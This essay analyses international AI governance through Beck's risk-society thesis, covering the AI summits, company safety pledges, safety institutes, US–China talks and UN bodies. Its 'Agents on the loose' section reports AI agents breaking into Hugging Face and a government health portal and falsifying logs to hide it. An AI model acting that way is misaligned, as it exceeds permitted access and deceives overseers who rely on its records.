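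Applied to AI, his thesis predicts that rival governments will start to talk, that those which refuse will suffer for it and, in its strong version, that the rivals will eventually bind themselves. Agreements made while people are frightened should weaken later unless they become rules or institutions. AI is a better test of the thesis than earthquakes or hurricanes because in 2023 it had caused frauds and accidents but no catastrophe, so governments were acting almost entirely on expectation.

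AI was quickly staged as a global risk. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months tens of millions of people were using it. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, signed it too. Beck called the definition of risk a power game, and here some of the people who warned most effectively of the danger were also producing it. Sceptics suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back smaller competitors.

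### How a summit works

The AI summits have no founding treaty, secretariat or rules of procedure. A government offers to host, often with a partner, and decides whom to invite and what to discuss. Britain and South Korea co-chaired the Seoul summit, and France and India co-chaired the Paris summit. A host therefore has far more influence than the host of a UN climate conference, where almost every state attends by right and unfinished business carries over from year to year.

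Diplomats do most of the drafting before a summit opens. For Paris, a working group of 29 states, six international organizations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organizations met for seven months to look for points of agreement, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier. The EU's member states approved the final statement on the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that they voted in writing, after two extensions, and classed the text as a non-binding instrument.

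A government that endorses an AI summit declaration takes on no legal duty. It only agrees to be listed, and it can do so late, as New Zealand did almost a year after the Bletchley summit. A government that dislikes the text can leave its name off, but it cannot stop the others from endorsing it, whereas at a climate conference it could block agreement. An AI summit is therefore very unlikely to collapse as the Antalya conference did. But the list of names matters as much as the wording, because a declaration that a rival has not endorsed cannot show that rivals agree.

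Follow-up on summit promises depends largely on the next host. The programme for the second meeting, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), set aside time for a few participants to report on how they were keeping their promises from the first. No body exists to check those reports or to ask for them again.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted his country to be the home of AI safety regulation and invited governments to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) spoke of giving people "the peace of mind that we will keep them safe". Beck thought that such promises backfire, as in the BSE crisis.

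The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They recognized a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned problems of control as well as misuse.

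The signatories' reasons for cooperating closely resemble Beck's. The risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what the models could do, which is his point about incalculability. Many of the risks were also "inherently international in nature", and so best addressed through cooperation. But the signatories said twice that their policies might differ according to "national circumstances", so each government kept the right to decide how to respond. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international research network and meet again in 2024.

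The 2023 Bletchley Park summit supported Beck's claim about enforced communication. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and a Chinese vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, appeared on the same stage. Two weeks earlier, Raimondo's department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and the restrictions stayed in force. The two governments agreed that AI might cause a catastrophe while the United States was trying to slow China's AI development.

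Britain did not invite China to the part of the summit on practical measures. On the second day, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU met executives from ten companies to discuss how governments and developers could cooperate on testing. Four large developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

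### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit produced a short text by leaders and a longer one by ministers. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. Ten countries and the EU, the same governments that had attended the second day at Bletchley, endorsed the leaders' declaration. In it, they wrote only of a "broad range of risks".

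The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU were much more precise, naming two "severe risks". An AI system might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The first risk comes close to the "individualization of war" that Beck had feared 18 years earlier.

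The United States and Britain endorsed both texts, while China endorsed neither. The description of the danger became more specific just as the main rival dropped out, and the simplest explanation is that allies find it easier to be specific with one another.

In the most promising commitment of the series, ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, in which a known limit made cooperation much easier, suggest why this commitment mattered. Governments would choose an AI threshold rather than discover it, but if they agreed on one, they could still hold each other to it.

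In Seoul, sixteen companies signed a separate set of promises. They included two firms from the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu.ai, which accepted obligations about severe risk that the Chinese government had not endorsed.

### Paris, February 2025

By the time France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, Donald Trump had returned to office and the subject had shifted toward investment. President Emmanuel Macron used the meeting to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the European Commission presented a plan to raise €200 billion.

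The copy of the final statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories: 58 countries (including China), the EU and the African Union Commission. The statement does not contain the words "catastrophic" or "severe". Its longest passages are about access to AI for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and market concentration. A short paragraph describes "Trust and Safety" as a condition for enjoying the benefits of AI, and the only specific danger in it is the risk to "information integrity", meaning false or misleading information.

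The signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. They did not mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. They founded a platform for AI in the public interest, announced an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network to study AI's effects on work. For follow-up, they looked forward to events that others were organizing, including conferences in Kigali and Shanghai.

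The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and criticized excessive regulation. A British spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. Critics in Britain suspected that the real reason was to avoid annoying Washington, which the government denied. If the British explanation is taken at face value, Britain wanted a stronger statement while the United States thought the existing one was too close to regulation, so no text could have satisfied both.

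Beck expected states to suffer for such refusals, but it is difficult to find evidence that the United States did. Dozens of governments signed without it, but none made access to its own market or technology conditional on signing. A year later, the next host wrote a text that the United States could accept.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India presented the fourth summit as the first in the global South. It drew more than half a million visitors, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration appeared late on Saturday, 21 February, a day later than expected, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports. At first 86 countries and two international organizations endorsed it, and the total later rose to 91. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists the United States, Britain,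 China and Russia among them.

The declaration has seven parts, which the Indian hosts called "chakras". Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, summarizes them as sharing AI resources more widely, economic growth, science, social empowerment, training people, efficiency, and "secure and trusted" systems. Safety is one of the seven subjects, and the principles are voluntary. The endorsers also agreed to respect national sovereignty. In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), the internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis finds no commitments on enforceable safety standards or shared research, and no mention of the scientific panel and dialogue on AI that the United Nations had just set up. He notes that the earlier summits had not aimed at binding standards either.

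The American endorsement shows how little the declaration committed countries to. During the summit Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States then joined China and Russia in endorsing the declaration, which is consistent with that position only if the declaration does not govern AI.

Investment was easier to agree on, with pledges that Komaitis puts at around $250 billion. Fortune sums up the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Companies also made new promises. They had talked about thresholds for intolerable risk in Seoul, but in New Delhi they offered to share statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

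### How the wording on danger changed

| Text | Signatories | United States | Britain | China | Strongest words on danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes | yes | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no | "broad range of risks" |
| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no | "severe risks" |
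| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | no | no | yes | "risks of AI to information integrity" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organizations at first | yes | yes | yes | none, beyond the aim of "secure and trusted" AI |

The first and last declarations are the only ones that the United States, Britain and China all endorsed. The first is about the dangers of AI and the last is mostly about its benefits, so what the three countries could agree to say had changed by 2026.

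The number of signatories roughly tripled as the wording grew milder, which fits Barrett's model of treaties. But the growth in numbers cannot fully explain the milder wording. Bletchley and the Seoul ministers' meeting were almost the same size, and several governments that had written of severe risks in Seoul, such as France and India, later hosted summits where the phrase disappeared. These governments had changed their priorities even though the danger had not receded, since the models were much more capable in 2026 than in 2023.

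### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments backed a common scientific assessment of advanced AI, and the British government asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit and the first full report in January 2025. Around a hundred experts contributed, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The report sets out the evidence on what AI can do, the risks it poses and how well safeguards work, and leaves policy to governments.

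The International AI Safety Report has lasted better than anything else from the summits. Yoshua Bengio's team published two shorter updates in late 2025 and a second full report in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. China took part throughout, but the United States, which had backed the first report, did not back the second.

The report has influenced the summits less than its founders hoped. In Seoul, the leaders intended to use it to guide and align their policies. In Paris, less than two weeks after the first full edition came out, the signatories did not mention it, though they did mention the UN's planned panel. This would not have surprised Beck, who gave more weight to the staging of risks than to expert consensus. Regular, carefully worded reports may be the kind of knowledge most likely to last, but also the least likely to alarm people.

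### The network of institutes

Britain announced an AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own the same week. Their staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In Seoul the leaders declared their "shared ambition" to link these institutes, and in November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU.

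The British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024, and members of the network ran joint exercises to check whether their tests gave the same results in different languages. This work was useful, but it took place among governments that were already on good terms.

Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, leaving aside bias and freedom of speech. This arguably did not weaken its work on the dangers that Beck had in mind. The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which still tests for cyber and biological risks, and also told it to guard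 against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That September the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones.

In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members still meet and compare methods. Technical bodies can evidently outlive the political mood that created them, though a government can also keep such a body and change its purpose, as the United States did.

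### The company promises

The Seoul commitments are the most exact promises in the whole series. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, shows what the sixteen companies undertook to do:

- publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, with an explanation of how they had chosen them;
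- assess their models against these thresholds, including before release;
- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below them.

Four more companies joined later, which brought the total to 20 according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

Most of the first group kept the promise to publish. By March 2025, METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, had listed at least ten of the sixteen in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Of these, xAI met the deadline only with a draft, missed its own date for the final version and published it in August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had issued frameworks before the Seoul summit, so it cannot have prompted those. It probably prompted some of the others, since several companies published theirs in the days around the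 Paris deadline. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, still found no published framework for at least one of the developers it compared.

The frameworks' content is much weaker than the publication record. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers. The median score was 18 percent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54 percent. The assessment also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. This vagueness matters most for the promise not to deploy. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, so an outsider can seldom prove a breach.

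People could press companies to keep the promises that were concrete. In Seoul, the companies had also promised to report publicly what their models can and cannot do. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its safety information only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, while the company said it was honouring them. The episode resembles, on a smaller scale, the campaigns that followed the Helsinki Final Act.

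The commitments have had their strongest effect through law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and an official code of practice published in 2025 asks its signatories for a safety framework. California passed a law the same year that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A voluntary promise made at a summit helped set the standard for these binding rules, but the European Union and California enacted them separately, each for its own market, and no government accepted a duty to another.

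### Two interpretations

The hopeful interpretation is that governments acted quickly. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, whereas the United States and China both accepted a text about catastrophic harm from AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, although no such harm had happened. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called it a landmark agreement. On this view, the declarations, which were never meant to be treaties, gave governments a common vocabulary and a reason to build institutes, and the talks have since spread to other forums, including the UN. Even the mild New Delhi text kept China, Russia and the United States in the same talks.

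The sceptical interpretation is that cooperation declined over the same four meetings. Ministers in Seoul promised risk thresholds and did not deliver them. Safety was reduced to a paragraph of the declaration in Paris and to one of seven themes in New Delhi. Governments competed to announce investments, and the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, told its safety institute to defend their interests abroad. Race models predict something like this among rivals who fear losing more than they fear an accident. On this view, the summits might have only briefly interrupted the race, until governments understood how much money and power were at stake.

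Both accounts can also be criticised for treating safety from catastrophe as the proper subject and everything else as a distraction. Few of the countries at Bletchley were poor, and more than half of the governments that endorsed the New Delhi text had not been at Bletchley. For a government without AI companies or many data centres, the more pressing danger may be that its people will miss the benefits of AI and depend on foreign systems for schools and hospitals. Komaitis calls India's emphasis on health, farming and education a useful corrective to a narrow concern with existential risks. Beck's critics in East Asia had made a similar point about deficiency risks. When more governments take part in defining a danger, they may define it differently from the first twenty-eight.

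This explains much of the change in wording but little of the behaviour of the United States and Britain. Both had helped to write the warnings of 2023 and knew more about the technology than almost anyone else, yet they then emphasised the danger less abroad. Elections explain some of that, since neither Sunak nor President Joe Biden was still in office by the time of the Paris summit. The new governments could drop the subject easily because their predecessors had left nothing binding.

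The causal tests I applied to earlier cases give a mixed result here. The talks began after the danger had become a public concern, and governments discussed the danger itself at Bletchley. But they also had other reasons to take part. Sunak wanted a role for Britain, the United States wanted to shape the rules, and China wanted recognition as a country that helps make them. The declaration also required them to give up almost nothing, so even a slight worry would have been enough for them to sign. Bletchley is therefore decent evidence that a shared danger makes rivals talk, but it doesn't do much to show that they will make concessions.

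On the scale of degrees of cooperation, the summits began with contact and a common statement, and after four summits they have gone no further. More governments now take part, but the summits produce less of substance. Binding rules on AI have come instead from domestic and European law and from a Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in 2024. The convention mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and China has not signed it.

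### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government wants to promote AI as a source of innovation, prosperity and social progress, and to work out what trustworthy and responsible development requires. It also hopes for partnerships that continue after the summit.

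The Swiss government expects the 2027 Geneva AI summit to cost about six million francs. To save money, it has decided against a meeting of heads of state and government and wants companies to pay part of the cost, according to Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf*. PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027* adds that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results. That rule will need watching because some likely sponsors build the systems under discussion. In September 2026 the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, said he was convinced the summit would succeed despite its rather small budget, as Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports.

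The absence of leaders may not matter much, because in Seoul the leaders settled for general phrases and the ministers wrote the precise ones. The organizer, Fabiola Gianotti, ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. CERN's member states, some of which had been at war less than ten years before they founded it, fund it roughly in proportion to their national income and decide its programme together, so she has experience of governments sharing authority. The two aims for Geneva do not call for shared authority or mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by February 2025.

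## The United States, China and the United Nations on AI danger

Dozens of governments attended the AI summits, but companies in only two countries, the United States and China, build the most capable systems. Each country sees the other as its main rival, and neither can keep the other's software off the internet. If Beck was right that a shared danger makes even enemies talk, it should make these two talk. Officials on both sides have also said publicly why they talk, and readers can compare their reasons with what else their governments did in the same weeks.

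### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Relations were recovering from a bad year. In February an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, and the Chinese defence minister had refused to take his American counterpart's call about it. On AI and several other subjects, the achievement of the meeting was that the two governments were talking again. The presidents also restored contacts between their armed forces.

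American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and they issued no joint statement. No second round took place before Biden left office. The two governments were more accommodating at the United Nations, where each supported the other's non-binding General Assembly resolution on AI that year. The American resolution, in March, was about safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one, in July, was about helping poorer countries develop their own AI capabilities.

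According to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz), Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. This was the two states' most specific joint statement on AI up to then. Neither government had to give anything up, because neither wanted to leave that decision to a machine. The agreement fits Beck's idea of risk well, since the presidents were ruling out something that had never happened. But it led to nothing further, and the talks had to start again under Donald Trump.

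### Agents on the loose

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks online by itself, such as searching websites, writing code or logging in to accounts. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

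In Beck's terms, the break-ins were side effects, whereas a hacker's attack would be an intended danger. However, a government whose hospital network fails cannot tell at first which kind it faces. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, worried about agents gaining access to sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how one government would then convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

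Neither break-in is known to have affected China. The incidents mattered to Washington and Beijing because they made it easy to imagine a worse one between the two countries. This is close to what Beck meant by staging, except that the scenario came from real, small-scale events.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, lead their countries' trade negotiations. They met in New York shortly before Xi's state visit in September 2026 and added AI to an agenda that included tariff cuts and the extension of a trade truce. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

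On 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, led by diplomats and security officials. This time the officials in charge of AI were also negotiating tariffs.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries had set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed on a communication channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general, not only for systems that surpass people.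 The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The next day, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two arrangements and called the subject artificial intelligence.

The governments therefore issued parallel statements instead of a joint one, and could not agree on a name. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". During the visit, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted the talks with Trump's public rejection of such guardrails.

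### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should protect both countries against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

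Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but the governments announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes.

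Bessent reported the most substantial result in a television interview after the trip. He said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military operations on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote about human control over AI in general and named no limits on military systems.

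Bessent's two formulas differ in meaning, because an army makes many military decisions that are not major operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. An officer might approve a whole operation once or have to confirm every strike, and both would count as human involvement. The Lima promise covered much less but left little doubt about what it ruled out.

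On 20 November Trump made his own announcement, telling reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details on the guardrails' content, timing or application. The announcement was still a change of tone from September, when Trump had said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

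Officials had separately arranged the second round of the dialogue for 27 November, eight days after the presidents met, and again prepared it within the trade consultations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese outlet UDN. As of early December, Trump and Xi were expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says Putin unlikely to attend Florida G20*. The formal agenda leaves little room for AI rules. The United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) described in July how Washington was cutting back the agenda.

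### What the incident channel leaves open

A channel between the United States and China for AI incidents needs rules that a nuclear hotline does not, and the two governments have published none. A missile launch is unmistakable, and government soldiers watch for it. An AI agent may move through foreign computers for some time before anyone notices, and the company that built it may be the first to find out.

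Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the word covers a stolen model, a break-in with the help of AI or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA he expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at the Australian portal would probably count under Triolo's standard, but under Chan's only if it had done serious damage.

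Nobody has said who would staff either end of the channel. Triolo thought it would need technical staff, who could work in existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former safety institute. But it has published an unflattering evaluation of Chinese models, so officials in Beijing may hesitate to tell it about a failure of their own. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders, who would need advisers able to explain it.

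Triolo thought that both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to domestic authorities, because governments can report only what they know. California already requires this of large developers, but it gives them up to 15 days unless lives are in immediate danger. The reports go to the state's emergency office, which has no role in foreign policy.

The White House and Xinhua mention a channel, but nothing published requires a government to use it, reply to an alert, help stop an AI agent or hand over the logs that would show what the agent did. Such a channel can go unused, as it did in the balloon affair of 2023, when the two defence ministers had a telephone link and China declined the call.

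Governments have solved a similar problem before. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet authorities kept silent until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. By September, states had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and both the United States and China belong to it. A state must report an accident at once if released radioactive material may cross a border and affect another country's safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and answer requests for further information. The convention lets states decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A similar treaty for AI would at least settle when a state must send an alert, what the alert must contain and the state's duty to answer questions. It could exempt military systems in the same way.

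States took only five months to agree on the nuclear convention, which suggests that danger can make them cooperate. But they did so after a catastrophe whose radiation anyone could measure with a Geiger counter. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, expects military AI to follow the same course. He told VOA that deadly mistakes would recur until a "catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and that governments should prepare before then. Beck's theory implies that expecting such an error will lead them to prepare, which Liao evidently doubts.

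An alert that explains how an agent escaped also has to reveal something about what a government's systems can do, which is valuable to the other side in a race. Triolo thought the channel might last through periods of tension if the governments could protect sensitive information. An agreement on what an alert may leave out could therefore matter as much as one on what it must contain.

### Did danger cause the agreement?

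The timing supports Beck's argument. The United States proposed the alert system about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and Bessent said the aim was to avoid misunderstandings over shared risks. The agreement deals with the danger itself, and an alert system has little other use. Without the break-ins, it would be hard to explain the choice of an alert system over some other gesture of goodwill.

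Trump's change of tone also suggests that fear had an effect. KJZZ notes that he announced the joint guardrails while under pressure over technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. Republicans had just suffered losses in the midterm elections, in which voters of both parties opposed the unchecked growth of data centres. Beck expected governments that ignore a danger to suffer politically, and this may have been happening to Trump at home.

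But both governments had other reasons to agree. The AI channel was part of a package under which each country was to cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods and the two extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports. China badly wanted to stop the United States from adding export controls, and agreeable talks on AI were one way of keeping Trump friendly. Chan thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve the discussions, so on his view Trump could talk because he felt safe rather than threatened.

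The export controls are the strongest evidence against a change of priorities. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rules were aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres because they cannot buy the chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, and Trump said after the summit that he wanted to sell China only "older chips". At the press conference where he promised joint guardrails, he also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

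Bessent saw no contradiction between talking with China and racing against it. He argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said were being used for cyberattacks. This is the "saviour premium" from the models of races, and the argument sounds more persuasive as the technology looks more dangerous. The Chinese economist Cui Fan concluded that Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Such an agreement can last only as long as China accepts second place or thinks it can catch up despite the controls.

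Both attempts at AI talks began during a general thaw, in 2023 after the balloon incident and in 2026 after the trade war. The reconciliation between Greece and Turkey was similar, in that a disaster helped along diplomacy already under way. Danger put AI on the agenda and shaped the channel, but better relations gave the two governments the opportunity to agree. Supporting Beck's claim that danger forces enemies to communicate would require a case in which they talked about AI while relations were otherwise bad. The end of the trade truce in January 2027 may provide one, if Washington and Beijing go back to raising tariffs and still answer each other's alerts.

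Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought that the modest results of September were close to the most the relationship would allow. They are enough to count as enforced communication, because two states that openly compete for supremacy have agreed to warn each other about accidents, as the superpowers did with the hotline of 1963. On the scale of cooperation, the two states have reached contact, along with parallel statements that fall just short of a common one.

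### What the United Nations can require

Most governments have no part in these talks. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the secretary-general, published *Governing AI for Humanity*. It examined seven international initiatives outside the United Nations, including the G20's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. The G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took part in none.

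Fewer than 118 of the UN's 193 members are now in none of the initiatives. The other 75 were already in at least one, and 86 countries backed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 when it first appeared, so at least 11 of those, and probably many more, were new. The figure can improve quickly without much changing for the countries concerned, since endorsing the declaration gave them no say in how anyone builds AI.

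The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025 that are open to countries left out elsewhere. Both deal only with civilian uses of AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government delegates. They summarize research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in an annual report, without telling governments what to do. The United States voted against their appointment by the General Assembly in February 2026. The panel's work resembles the International AI Safety Report, but the panel has the advantage that all UN members had a say in setting it up. It cannot inspect laboratories or demand companies' test results, so it depends on what developers choose to publish.

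The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting at which governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The chairs sum up the discussion, but no government has to agree to the summary or act on it. The dialogue gives a country such as Chad a rare chance to question the United States and China directly, though they can ignore its questions. If Beck is right about threat publics, such questioning could matter later.

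The Security Council is the one UN body that could impose rules on AI. All UN members must carry out its binding decisions, whether or not they voted for them, so such rules would be a form of shared authority. On 23 September 2026, the day Xi arrived for his state visit, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, told the council that AI could put everyone at risk, the Associated Press reported. Their briefing did not oblige states to do anything. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members with a veto, so the council can restrain them only if they agree. If they did agree, they would hardly need the council to restrain themselves, but it could also bind other states, which a deal between Washington and Beijing could not do.

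### The Council of Europe convention

The only treaty among these instruments is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The European Union, Britain and the United States, then under Biden, signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed later.

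Under the convention, states must make sure that the use of AI by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from other private companies' use of AI, but they can choose how. People affected by an AI system must have a way to complain, and each state has to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The parties report to one another in regular conferences, and no court enforces the convention.

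The Council of Europe's AI convention, which China has not signed, does not cover most of the dangers that Washington and Beijing discuss. It excludes national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and largely leaves out research and development. It might therefore not cover an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory test, unless the test itself could interfere with human rights.

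The convention comes into force after five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened for signature, no state had ratified it. Britain and the other signatories signed within hours or months, but ratification, which creates the legal duties, takes longer and gets little attention, as it did with the second period of the Kyoto Protocol.

The table places the instruments on the scale of degrees of cooperation.

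| Instrument | Who takes part | What it can require | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on AI | two states | further meetings | contact |
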